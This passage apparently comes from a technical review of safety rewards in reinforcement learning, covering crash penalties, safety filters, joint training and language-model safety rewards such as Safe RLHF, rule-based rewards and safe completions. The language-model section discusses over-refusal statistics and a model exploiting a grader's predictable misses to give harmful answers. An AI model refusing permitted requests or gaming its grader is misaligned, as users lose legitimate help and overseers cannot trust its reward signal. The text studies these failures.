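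The crash penalty must exceed 19 to remove the incentive to crash here, and 199 if the goal is 200 steps away. Discounting limits how large the penalty must be, because at γ = 0.99 a penalty of 1 per step never adds up to more than 100. A crash penalty of 100 is therefore enough at any distance. A reward for arriving also works, and in the first example any reward above 9 makes walking to the goal worthwhile.

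However, a reward for reaching the goal helps only once the agent has found it. Until then, the agent can either crash, for a return of −11, or wander until the time limit, for a return of −100 if the limit is 100 steps. An untrained agent may learn to crash quickly and never explore far enough to find the goal.

Something like this may have happened in Hao's preliminary runs. When collisions ended the episode, the policy without the distance term collapsed to a collision rate of 100% during training. Hao describes this as a failure to learn and doesn't analyse the cause, but the reward could have encouraged the arm to crash. Each step carries a penalty of 0.05 plus the distance to the goal in metres. An arm that hovers 30 cm from the goal for the full 100 steps accumulates a penalty of 35, while the penalty for a collision is 0.2. Reaching the goal earns a bonus of 5 and is better than crashing,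 but until the agent finds the goal, crashing is far better than anything else it can do.

Hao let the arm pass through the pillars and subtracted 0.2 from the reward for each step inside one. This removed the incentive to end the episode, but collisions now lowered the reward only slightly. Policies without the distance term collided in 13.5% of runs even when they could observe the pillars, and in 83.1% when the pillars were nearly twice as wide. Hao suggests, but did not test, that the penalty was too small to make a detour worthwhile.

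### Survival bonuses and idling

Another remedy is to give the agent a bonus b for every step without a failure. In the example where the goal is 20 steps away, the reward per step becomes b − 1. Walking to the goal returns 20(b − 1), and crashing immediately returns (b − 1) − 10, assuming the crashing step also earns the bonus. Walking is better if b is above about 0.47.

A bonus above 1 causes the opposite problem. At b = 1.5, the agent gains 0.5 per step, so it gets a total reward of 10 by walking to the goal and 50 by standing still for 100 steps. The best policy is to avoid the goal as long as possible. Reaching the goal is the best policy only when the bonus is between 0.47 and 1, and that range depends on the distance to the goal, which may vary from run to run.

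The reason becomes clear when the bonus is written as a penalty. If an episode ends after T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ) − γ^T · b/(1 − γ)

A survival bonus of b per step is equivalent to a constant b/(1 − γ), which is the same for every policy, minus a penalty of b/(1 − γ) when the episode ends. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step is equivalent to a penalty of 100 for any ending, so it penalizes reaching the goal as much as crashing. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless in a task that never ends, but here the agent has some control over when the episode ends.

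A survival bonus of b per step is potential-based shaping with an incorrect terminal potential. If Φ is −b/(1 − γ) in every state, then γΦ − Φ equals b. The theorem requires Φ to be 0 at the end of the episode, which would give the agent a reward of b/(1 − γ) for ending it and cancel the effect of the bonus. To keep the effect for crashes only, the designer can give a reward of b/(1 − γ) for reaching the goal and nothing for crashing. Alternatively, the episode can continue at the goal, where the agent keeps collecting the bonus.

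Idling is a fault only if the same policy also has a job to do.

Even without a survival bonus, an agent can fall into the inaction trap described earlier. In tests by Haque and colleagues, one baseline collided in only 3% of runs when it had to push a moving cube, compared with 5% for their own method, so it would have ranked first on collision rate alone. But it succeeded in only 5% of runs, compared with 89% for their method. On a real robot that had to lift a bar off a conveyor, the same baseline avoided crowded areas and never removed a bar in ten attempts.

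### Time limits are not failures

Training episodes usually have a time limit so that the agent sees many different situations. Reaching the limit doesn't indicate whether the agent acted safely, but a program that records only that the episode ended can't distinguish a timeout from a crash.

Take a parked car with a penalty of 1 for failure, no other reward, runs of 100 steps and γ = 0.99. The car can stay parked forever, so its true value is 0. If the program treats the time limit as a failure, one in every hundred of its recorded steps has a reward of −1 and no future. The learned value V then satisfies

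V = 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 0.99 × V

which gives V = −0.50. A car that is bound to crash in about 68 steps has the same value. A safety filter with a threshold of 0 would reject the parked car, and no amount of further training would correct the error.

Leaving out the penalty isn't enough if the reward has positive terms. Suppose the parked car earns 1 per step, which makes its true value 100. If the program sets the value of everything after the time limit to 0, the learned value is 50. With a penalty-only reward, doing this leaves the parked car's value at 0 but raises the values of doomed states, because some runs stop just before the crash.

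The remedy is to do an ordinary backup at the time limit, using the estimated value of the next state as if the run had continued. The potential should also keep its usual value there instead of dropping to 0. Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated tasks, has separate flags for time limits and true endings for this purpose. If the deadline is part of the task itself, the state should include the time left.

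### Distance penalties at every step

The distance terms used by Hao and by Haque and colleagues apply at every step the robot spends close to an obstacle, and are meant to change the best policy. A potential-based version of Hao's term would leave the best policy unchanged, so the arm would still pass very close to the pillars, whereas the version Hao used keeps the arm away from them.

Charging by the step has a side effect, which is that moving slowly costs more. Hao's distance term has a weight of 1.5 and applies within 8 cm of a pillar, and a step inside a pillar costs 0.2 more. For an arm that passes a single pillar of radius 3 cm in a straight line, these two terms add up to roughly the following:

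| Path | Speed | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Through the centre of the pillar | 5 cm per step | 3.6 |
| 2 cm clear of the surface | 5 cm per step | 1.6 |
| 2 cm clear of the surface | 1.25 cm per step | 6.2 |

At full speed, the careful path incurs a smaller total penalty than going through the pillar, as intended. But if the arm moves less than about 2 cm per step, passing safely incurs a larger total penalty than going through the pillar at full speed. The gap between Hao's two pillars makes this worse because it is only 6.4 cm wide. In the exact middle, both pillars' terms apply and the penalty is about 1.1 per step, compared with 1.7 at the centre of a pillar.

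Robots working near people are normally expected to slow down, but Hao's arm had no reason to, since every step incurred a penalty and a collision had no physical effect. The steeper formula of Haque and colleagues, −β/(d + ε), also penalizes every step. With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, six steps at 5 cm incur the same total penalty as one step in contact.

One solution is to multiply the penalty by the distance moved, so that a path incurs the same total penalty at any speed. Standing still next to an obstacle then incurs no penalty, which may or may not be acceptable. Another is to score only the closest approach, as in the previous section. Making the collision penalty larger than any plausible total of distance penalties also works, but it brings back the problem of choosing a number.

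Distance penalties also give negative rewards inside the safe set, so a filter with a threshold of 0 would reject safe states near obstacles, as it did for the satellite.

### How well distance and barrier terms have worked

In Hao's experiments, policies trained with the distance term reached the goal without a collision in 89.4% of runs when the pillars were widened to 5.5 cm, compared with 9.5% for policies trained without it. The term also reduced collisions during training. Half of the 30 policies trained with it had stopped colliding for good by the first check, after 15,000 steps. Without it, the median policy took about 127,500 steps to stop, and nine policies were still colliding when training ended at 150,000 steps.

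Besides taking longer paths, policies trained with the term reached fewer of the goals at the far edge of the area, 84% compared with 98% elsewhere, although they didn't collide on the way. Doubling the term's weight to 3 stopped three of ten policies from learning to reach the goal at all. At the normal weight, the same happened to a few policies trained with other algorithms. With SAC, two of 20 reached the goal in fewer than half of their runs.

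How the agent learns can matter as much as the reward. Haque and colleagues gave the same distance rewards to a version of their method that changed the robot's whole path at once instead of one part at a time. This version collided in 30% of runs with the cube, six times as often as the full method. They attribute this to the many simultaneous changes, which made it hard for the agent to tell which one had caused a collision.

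A related design uses a barrier, which takes effect only when the agent exceeds its limits. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a barrier with a plain cost penalty. Both lower the probability of costly actions directly instead of changing the reward. The plain penalty multiplies an action's probability by e^(−β × predicted cost), where β sets the strength, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The barrier uses only the part of the predicted cost that exceeds the remaining budget. If an action has a predicted cost of 2 and the budget is 3, the barrier leaves its probability unchanged before rescaling, while the plain penalty at β = 1 reduces it to 14% of its original value.

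The results on a simulated task called SafeDarkRoom were:

| Strength β | Return, plain penalty | Return, barrier | Cost, plain penalty | Cost, barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.647 | 0.780 | 2.043 | 1.816 |
| 0.5 | 0.644 | 0.765 | 1.972 | 1.800 |
| 1 | 0.633 | 0.769 | 1.833 | 1.750 |

The weakest barrier had a higher return and a slightly lower cost than the strongest penalty. The return differed much more than the cost, so most of the benefit came from not discouraging actions that the budget allowed. Each model was trained with its own rule at β = 1, and only the strength changed during testing.

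A barrier term in the reward constrains a policy less strictly than a filter that blocks actions. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) calls barrier shaping a soft mechanism and notes that violations can still occur, particularly early in training or when conditions change. This matches Hao's results, where the distance term eliminated collisions at the pillar size used in training, but 5.3% of runs at the largest size still ended in a collision or passed through one.

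## Training the safety policy apart from the task, or together with it

A safety filter uses separate policies for safety and the task, unlike a safety term in the task reward. Joint methods learn safety and the task together in a single value function.

### How a filter works

At every time step, the filter goes through the same routine:

1. The task policy observes the state and proposes an action.
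2. The safety critic estimates the safety value of that action.
3. If the value is at or above the threshold, the system carries out the proposed action. If not, the safety policy picks an action and the system carries out that one.

If the toy car is six cells from the wall at speed 3, and the task policy proposes coasting, the safety value is −0.81. This is below the threshold of 0, so the safety policy takes over and brakes. The car is now four cells away at speed 2. If the task policy proposes coasting again, the filter allows it, because coasting would leave the car two cells away, where it can still stop.

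A penalty inside the task reward must outweigh what the agent could earn by failing, but it only has to give a safe action the highest value in each state. A safety reward used to train a filter's critic has no task reward to outweigh, but the critic's values for all actions the task policy might propose must fall on the correct side of a single threshold. These can include reckless actions the safety policy would never choose, so the critic's training data must include them.

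### Filters built on the probability of failure

Two methods from 2020 trained the critic to estimate the probability of failure. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced SQRL, which trains first in a setting where failures do no harm and then on the real task. Its critic gives a failed state the value 1 and any other state the discounted expected value of the next state. The agent draws actions from the task policy and rejects any whose critic value exceeds a threshold, so SQRL needs no separate safety policy.

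The discount combines how likely a failure is and how soon it comes into a single value. At γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, the critic rejects an action with a 35% chance of failing on the next step (0.9 × 0.35 = 0.32) but accepts one that is certain to fail in 12 steps (0.9¹² = 0.28). *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared SQRL's critic with the true safe set of a small system. The critic found most of the states in that set, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

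Srinivasan and colleagues trained the critic only on runs in which it was already screening the actions, so that the crashes of a half-trained agent would not make careful actions look dangerous.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, used the same kind of critic and added a recovery policy that minimises the critic's estimate. They trained both on recorded examples of violations before the task began. They measured task successes relative to violations and found Recovery RL 2 to 20 times as efficient as the next best method in simulation and 3 times as efficient on a real robot.

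Thananjeyan and colleagues also noticed a problem with how steps are recorded when the filter overrides the task policy. Suppose the task policy proposes driving forward, the filter stops the robot, and the program records the action as stopping, with no reward. The learner then updates its value for stopping but not for driving forward, so it may keep proposing to drive forward. To avoid this, they stored the proposed action with the outcome, as if driving forward at that spot had the effect of stopping.

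### Why a perfect filter doesn't reduce the best return

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, proves that a perfect filter doesn't limit what the task policy can learn, though people often worry that filters do. A perfect filter passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. Here, an action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in the safe set.

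Suppose a state offers three actions. One is unsafe and would return 10, and the two safe ones return 4 and 3. The filter replaces the unsafe action with the safe one that returns 3. An agent trained with the filter therefore gets 3 when it proposes the unsafe action, so it learns to propose the safe action that returns 4. An agent trained without the filter learns to propose the unsafe action, and gets 3 once the filter is applied.

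The proof applies this reasoning to the Bellman backup. If φ(s, a) is the action that comes out of the filter, the backup behind the filter is

V(s) = max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · expected V(s′)]

The actions that can come out are exactly the safe ones, because the filter lets nothing else through and passes each safe action when the task policy proposes it. The maximum is therefore the same as in

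V(s) = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ · expected V(s′)]

which is the backup for the best policy that never leaves the safe set. Both are contractions, so they have the same single solution. It makes no difference to that solution which safe action the filter substitutes, although a poor substitute may slow learning down.

The result depends on these assumptions:

- Every run starts in the safe set, which must not be empty.
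- Rewards are bounded, and neither they nor the system's behaviour change over time.
- The filter is perfect and stays fixed while the task policy learns.
- The learning algorithm would converge on an ordinary problem of this kind, and it still explores enough behind the filter.

Under these assumptions, the agent also never fails during training, whatever actions the task policy proposes. If the same filter stays in place after training, a policy whose return with the filter is within ε of the best possible is also within ε of the best safe policy's return.

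Recovery RL violates the third assumption because it keeps updating its critic and recovery policy during the task. Sue and colleagues also violate it, because they train the two policies together. The result also helps little where every useful action carries some risk, since the best safe policy for the delivery robot is to stay at home.

### Tests with learned filters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task the car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a wall. They trained a safety policy and critic on the discounted safety margin and built two filters from them. The value-based filter compared the critic's estimate with a threshold. The rollout-based filter used a simulator check like Hsu and colleagues' check. It allowed an action if the safety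 policy could then bring the car almost to rest within 100 steps without a violation.

Over five training runs per task, the rollout filter had no violations. The value-based filter had some, though fewer than CPO or unfiltered SAC. On the goal task, both filtered policies earned about as much as unfiltered SAC. On the circle task, the policy with the rollout filter earned clearly more. A filter can't raise the best possible return, so this difference must come from learning. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter removed attempts that would have ended at the wall, which left more useful driving in the data.

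Their violation counts cover only the task policy's training, so "zero violations" doesn't include any crashes while the safety policy was learning. The safety policy had already trained for two million steps, whereas they compared the task policies over 100,000 or 150,000. That extra training may be worthwhile if one filter serves many tasks. The rollout filter's guarantee relies on a stationary car being safe, so it wouldn't apply to an aircraft.

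Neither filter met the theorem's definition of a perfect filter. The rollout filter can reject a safe action if the learned safety policy handles the next state badly. The experimenters chose the value-based filter's thresholds, 0.4 and 0.1, by trying several and keeping those with the highest return and fewest violations. Sue and colleagues also needed a threshold far above the theoretical value of 0.

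### Leaks, deadlock and sudden takeovers

If a learned critic is too lenient, training the task policy behind it may lead to more unsafe actions than the critic's average accuracy suggests. Training favors actions with high reward, and an unsafe shortcut that the critic wrongly accepts may have the highest reward available. A critic that is wrong about 1% of actions could then be wrong about a much larger share of the actions the trained policy proposes. Keeping a penalty for failure in the task reward discourages such shortcuts once the policy has tried them and failed.

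A critic that is too strict can block the task. If it rejects a narrow gap that the robot could safely drive through, and the gap is the only way to the goal, no amount of task training will get the robot there.

Even a perfect filter can lead to deadlock if the task policy was trained without it. Suppose a robot stands in front of a pillar, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.99. The straight route would take 5 steps and the way around takes 20. A task policy trained this way values the two routes at 0.96 and 0.83, so it proposes going straight. If the safety policy stops the robot, the state doesn't change, and the task policy proposes the same action again. If the safety policy backs away instead, the robot moves back and forth. Oh and colleagues call such oscillation "chattering". Their safety policy tended to slow a car to a stop near obstacles or turn it on the spot until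 the obstacles were out of sight.

Training behind the filter removes the incentive to go straight. If each outcome is stored under the proposed action, going straight means standing still for one step and then taking the detour, which is worth 0.99 × 0.83 = 0.82. The agent learns to take the detour immediately, which is worth 0.83, as long as it explores enough to find the way.

Sudden takeovers are harder to remove because a perfect filter, by definition, must not interfere with a safe action, so it does nothing until the last moment. With the car that needs 31 metres to stop from 80 km/h, the filter would let the driver approach the curb at full speed until the car was 31 metres away, and would then brake as hard as possible. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues describe in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* how a task policy that keeps pushing towards the border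 causes jittery takeovers, which are especially unwelcome when a person shares control.

A filter based on a control barrier function limits how fast the system may approach the border, so the car starts braking earlier and more gently. But this also rules out some safe actions, which can lower the best achievable return.

### Putting safety back into the task's values

The critic can also change what the task policy learns, instead of overruling it. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) multiplies each positive task reward by 1 − λQ, where Q is the critic's estimate of the discounted probability of failure and λ is a weight. With λ = 1, an estimated risk of 0.3 reduces a reward of 1 to 0.7. The paper also adds a penalty for failure that satisfies the bound of Thomas and colleagues, and derives a condition on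 λ under which safe actions have higher values than unsafe ones. In seven simulated robot tasks, the method had considerably fewer violations than six other methods, and its returns were similar or higher.

The rule for negative rewards multiplies them by λQ, so they count for more where the risk is higher and disappear where it is 0. As an odd side effect, a penalty for energy or time does nothing in exactly the states where the robot is safest, which changes the task.

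Another approach makes the objective depend on the state. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first find the states from which the current policy stays safe. In those states they improve the task return, and in the others they reduce a measure of danger such as γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. For deterministic systems with finitely many states, they prove that the set of safe states never shrinks and that the policy converges to the best safe one.

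Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to random outcomes by using the probability of a violation. They weight the task return by the chance of staying safe and the penalty for violations by the chance of failing. Where failure is possible but not certain, the objective combines both terms, so the relative size of the return and the penalty matters again. The paper proves convergence only to a locally optimal policy.

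### Capping task value by safety value

Rao and colleagues combine the two objectives inside the backup itself. Leaving out the worst-case disturbances they also allow for, it is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · min{r, g(s)} + γ · min{r + expected max Q(s′, a′), S(s, a)}

Here r is the task reward, g is the safety margin and S is the safety value of the action. A second critic learns S with the discounted margin backup, but for the current policy instead of the best possible one. If g and S are large, neither minimum has an effect, and the formula reduces to the ordinary task backup, r + γ · expected max Q(s′, a′). If an action leads to unavoidable failure, S is negative and caps the action's value, however much task reward would follow.

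With the policy fixed, the backup for S is a contraction for the same reason as before. If S is also fixed, the backup for Q is a contraction too, because capping two estimates at the same fixed number can't move them further apart, and multiplying by γ then shrinks the difference between them.

In practice both change. The policy takes the action with the highest Q, so a small change in Q can cause a large change in S. Suppose two actions have joint values of 5.00 and 5.01, and the policy's safety value is 8 if it takes the first and 2 if it takes the second. Raising the first value by 0.02 changes the preferred action, and the cap for earlier states can then rise from 2 to 8. The proofs for the two halves therefore don't carry over to the pair.

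The remedy is to make the safety critic learn faster than the joint critic. On update n, the step size might be 1/n^0.6 for the safety critic and 1/n for the joint critic. After a million updates, the joint critic's steps are about 250 times smaller. The policy then barely changes while the safety critic adjusts to it, so the cap used by the joint critic is nearly correct. When two actions are exactly tied, the policy may keep switching between them. Rao and colleagues handle this by averaging over the resulting safety values.

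They prove that learning then converges to values whose best actions are safe and earn as much reward as the best safe policy. But the theorem assumes that learning ends up near values that rate safe actions at 0 or above and unsafe ones clearly below 0, and it doesn't show that learning gets there from an arbitrary start. It also assumes that the safety critic gives unsafe actions clearly negative values, but discounting can make a distant failure look safe.

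### How much to scale the margin

The cap compares a distance with a sum of rewards, so the units matter. Suppose a robot can work forever in one of two places, with γ = 0.99. The first earns 0.9 per step at 0.3 metres from an obstacle, for a task value of 90. The second earns 0.2 per step at 1 metre, for a task value of 20. With the margin in metres, the caps reduce the joint values to 0.3 and 0.99, so the robot chooses the second place, which earns less. If the designer multiplies the margin by 1,000, the caps rise to 300 and 1,000, and the joint values return to 90 and 20.

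Rao and colleagues show that for rewards between 0 and R, a scale of

K = (2 − γ)R / [(1 − γ)δ]

is enough, where δ is the lowest safety value that any safe policy has before scaling. For R = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 101/δ. If no safe policy has a value below 0.1, a scale of 1,010 is enough, but if the lowest value is 0.001, the formula gives 101,000. If safe policies can come arbitrarily close to the border, the formula gives no finite scale. Scaling also can't correct an unsafe action that the critic rates as safe, since it leaves the sign unchanged.

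They measured the effect in a system small enough to solve exactly, a mass that had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, although the reward was highest 1.2 units away. The table shows how much less return each method earned than the best safe policy, with rewards of at most 1 per step. None of the methods let the mass go beyond the 1-unit limit.

| Method | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
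| Task policy trained without a filter, then filtered | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Safe action with the highest unfiltered task value | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Joint backup, K = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint backup, K = 10,000 | 0.54 | 3.04 |
| Joint backup, K = 1,000 | 5.61 | 11.20 |

The filtered methods lost a little because their task values included reward from beyond the limit, which the filter prevented them from collecting. The joint backup lost nothing at the largest scale but did worse than both filtered methods at half that scale. The table doesn't include a task policy trained behind the filter. Rao and colleagues computed the best safe policy by restricting the task backup to safe actions, and the proof by Oh and colleagues shows that training behind a perfect filter gives the same values. Training behind the filter would therefore also have lost nothing, and it doesn't require choosing a scale.

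### Joint training on simulated robots

For larger problems, Rao and colleagues trained neural networks with a version of SAC. They used 11 tasks in which an adversary pushed a simulated robot that had to move without falling or, in most tasks, without exceeding a speed limit. Each result below averages five training runs, with 300 test episodes per run. A violation counts once for every step it lasts.

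| Task | Return, joint | Return, filter | Violations per episode, joint | Violations per episode, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 | 1,170 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Balancing a pole | 999 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheetah with a speed limit | 2,238 | 1,152 | 0 | 0 |
| Walker with a speed limit | 2,057 | 576 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

The joint method earned more reward than the filter in 10 of the 11 tasks and never averaged more than 0.03 violations. Methods with a Lagrange multiplier sometimes earned more, but with more violations. On a walker without a speed limit, one of them had a return of 3,963 and 0.25 violations per episode, while the joint method had a return of 2,870 and no violations.

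These gaps are much larger than in the exact test, where filtering reduced returns only slightly. Rao and colleagues describe their filter as correcting a task policy that had learned without regard to safety, so the comparison again omits the method that Oh and colleagues recommend. Rao and colleagues also tuned the joint method's scale for each robot, using the highest value that caused neither violations nor unstable training. The chosen values were between 200 and 1,200. When they raised the scale from 200 to 2,000, returns generally rose and violations changed little, but training on the walker became unstable at high values.

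The learning rates also departed from the theory. The proof requires the ratio of the joint critic's learning rate to the safety critic's to shrink towards zero, but it was fixed at one half throughout training. Training was still stable, so these tasks may not need the strict condition.

### Choosing between separate and joint training

With exact values, a perfect filter and a large enough scale, both methods lead to the same policy, the best one that never leaves the safe set. In practice, they differ in how they reach that policy and in what happens when a network is wrong.

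A trained filter can protect the task policy while it learns. Rao and colleagues offer no such protection and note that it would require a safe start and a safe way of exploring. A filter can also be reused for a new task without retraining if the system and the failure set stay the same, whereas the joint method's safety critic must be retrained for each new task because it evaluates one task's policy.

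The joint method is useful when takeovers themselves cause problems, because one policy chooses every action and can slow down well before the border. If the scale is too small, the policy keeps farther from the border than necessary, which lowers reward but may also leave a margin for the network's errors. However, nothing checks the policy's actions once it is running. With an accurate simulator, a designer could also put a rollout filter around the joint policy, and the filter should rarely need to intervene.

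## Safety rewards for language models

For a language model that answers questions, a written content policy defines the failure set. The policy might forbid instructions for making a weapon, for example. A second model, the grader, reads each answer and labels whether it breaks the policy, because no sensor can measure this.

The rest fits the usual setting. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define the state as the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action as adding one token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward is usually 0 until the end, when the finished answer gets a single score. An episode is one answer, and γ is usually 1.

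### Which results carry over

Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so text generation is a deterministic system of the kind the penalty theorems cover. It is also an easy case, because a model can stop or change course after any token. An answer that hasn't yet broken the policy can therefore still end safely, so there are practically no irrecoverable states and the penalty doesn't have to make up for a delay before failure. If helpfulness earns between 0 and 1 per answer, any penalty above 1 makes a harmful answer score lower than a useless refusal, which earns 0.

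Contraction matters less for language models. Every answer ends, so γ = 1 causes no trouble in principle, and Yang and colleagues found that most current methods don't use Bellman backups. These methods score whole answers and make the better ones more likely.

The assumption that safe behaviour never incurs the penalty fails when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose an answer earns 1, minus a penalty of C if the grader flags it, and a refusal earns 0. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of good answers to one kind of harmless question, and the model can't predict which, answering earns 1 − 0.02C on average. Above C = 50, the best policy is therefore to refuse all such questions. Missed harm sets a lower limit on C. If the grader catches a random 60% of harmful answers, C must exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7, to make refusing better than giving a harmful answer. But if the misses follow a pattern that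 the model can learn, no penalty is large enough, because the model can give only the harmful answers that the grader passes.

Most designs also penalize the model for drifting from its starting version. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two versions differ. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. As with the randomness bonus in soft actor-critic, no finite penalty for a harmful answer makes that answer impossible. But at β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 between two answers changes their relative odds by a factor of about 22,000.

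### A cost model and graded rules

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually trains one reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to rank the same answers separately for helpfulness and for harm, and trained a model on each ranking. The reward model R scores helpfulness, and the cost model C scores harm. C is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones, like a safety margin with the sign reversed.

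They first wrote the goal as the highest expected R with C ≤ 0 for every answer. Because that is hard to guarantee, they trained on a limit for the average instead:

maximise expected R, subject to expected C + d ≤ 0

Here d sets how strict the limit is. The training objective is R − λC, where λ is an adjustable Lagrange multiplier. Because the limit applies to the average cost, very safe answers can offset a harmful one. For example, nine refusals with a cost of −3 each and one dangerous answer with a cost of 20 have an average cost of −0.7, which satisfies a limit of 0.

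Over three rounds of training a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. Researchers wrote new attack prompts before the later rounds, which accounts for some of the gain. Seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 all gave a worse balance than the adjustable one. In the later rounds, the cost model classified only about 85% of answers correctly.

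Several successors changed the constraint. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one replaces the limit on average cost with one that holds with high confidence, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the policy into simple statements that a grader can check, for example that an answer contains an apology or judges the user. The total reward is

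R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ comes from the grader and is usually the probability that one statement is true. Choosing the weights w is the problem of penalty size again. Mu and colleagues solved it by example. They generated four answers per prompt with a known order of merit, then fitted the weights to minimise

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse answer) − R_total(better answer))

which is 0 only if the better answer leads by at least 1.

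Human evaluators found that 97.3% of the resulting model's answers contained nothing forbidden and that it answered 97.0% of harmless requests. For a model trained on human safety labels, 100% of answers contained nothing forbidden, but it answered only 84.7% of harmless requests. The method requires a capable grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of statements correctly and the smallest 43.8%, and models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests.

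### Safe completions

OpenAI's models were traditionally trained either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that this approach is brittle by comparing two prompts that ask for the same details of a circuit for igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the prompt that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording. In dual-use fields such as biology, a student and an attacker may ask the same question, so a model that can only answer or refuse must either block the student or help the attacker.

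Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades the answer instead of the request. The reward is

r = h × s

The safety score s is 1 for an answer within the policy, 0 for a severe violation and between 0 and 1 for a borderline answer. The helpfulness score h, also from 0 to 1, measures how well an answer helps the user, either directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. Before this stage, the model learns from examples of full answers, high-level answers without operational detail, and refusals that redirect the user.

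OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The failure set used to consist of prompts seeking advice on wrongdoing, and now consists of answers that would materially lower the barrier to harm.

Some made-up scores for a dual-use question illustrate the effect of multiplying instead of adding:

| Answer | h | s | h × s | h + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
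| Nearly full answer with a borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.7 |
| High-level answer within the policy | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the product, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation, and nobody has to choose a weight. But the borderline answer still earns more than the one within the policy, so the reward trades some safety for helpfulness. A bare refusal earns no more than a severe violation, so only the credit for indirect helpfulness gives the model a reason to prefer refusing.

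The product also makes large risks worth taking when the model can't predict how the grader will rule. Suppose a full answer earns 1 if it's acceptable and 0 if it's a severe violation, while a high-level answer earns 0.6. By the break-even formula from the driving rewards, the two have the same expected reward when the full answer's chance of being a severe violation is (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0), or 40%. An extra penalty of 9 for severe violations would lower this break-even chance to 4%.

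Some later designs reward a bare refusal differently from a violation. In *SAVeR²* (2026), an unsafe answer scores 0, a safe one 0.5, and a safe and useful one 1. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives 1.5 points for a safe answer to a harmful prompt. For a sensitive prompt that the model should answer, it gives 0.5 points for safety and 1 for complying, so a needless refusal loses two thirds of the points.

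### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed, as far as possible, only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, which also differ in many other ways. A reasoning model graded four answers to each of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and on malicious ones it rose by more than 1 point on a 4-point scale. Much of the gain on malicious prompts follows from the scale, on which a hard refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores at least 2. The new reward encourages refusals with such advice. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage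 points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones.

Human reviewers provide better evidence, because they saw neither OpenAI's policy nor the models' names. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Comparison | Safe answers, refusal training | Safe answers, safe completions | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
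| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled pair differed in the same direction, as expected when the reward falls as violations become more severe.

### Refusal as standing still

A model that refuses everything never breaks the policy. Mu and colleagues produced one by accident when their first model trained on human safety labels refused every harmless request in the test set and got a perfect safety score. Only a third of the training examples for harmless requests included a badly rated refusal, so the reward model was trained on three times as many well-rated refusals as badly rated ones. The safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data.

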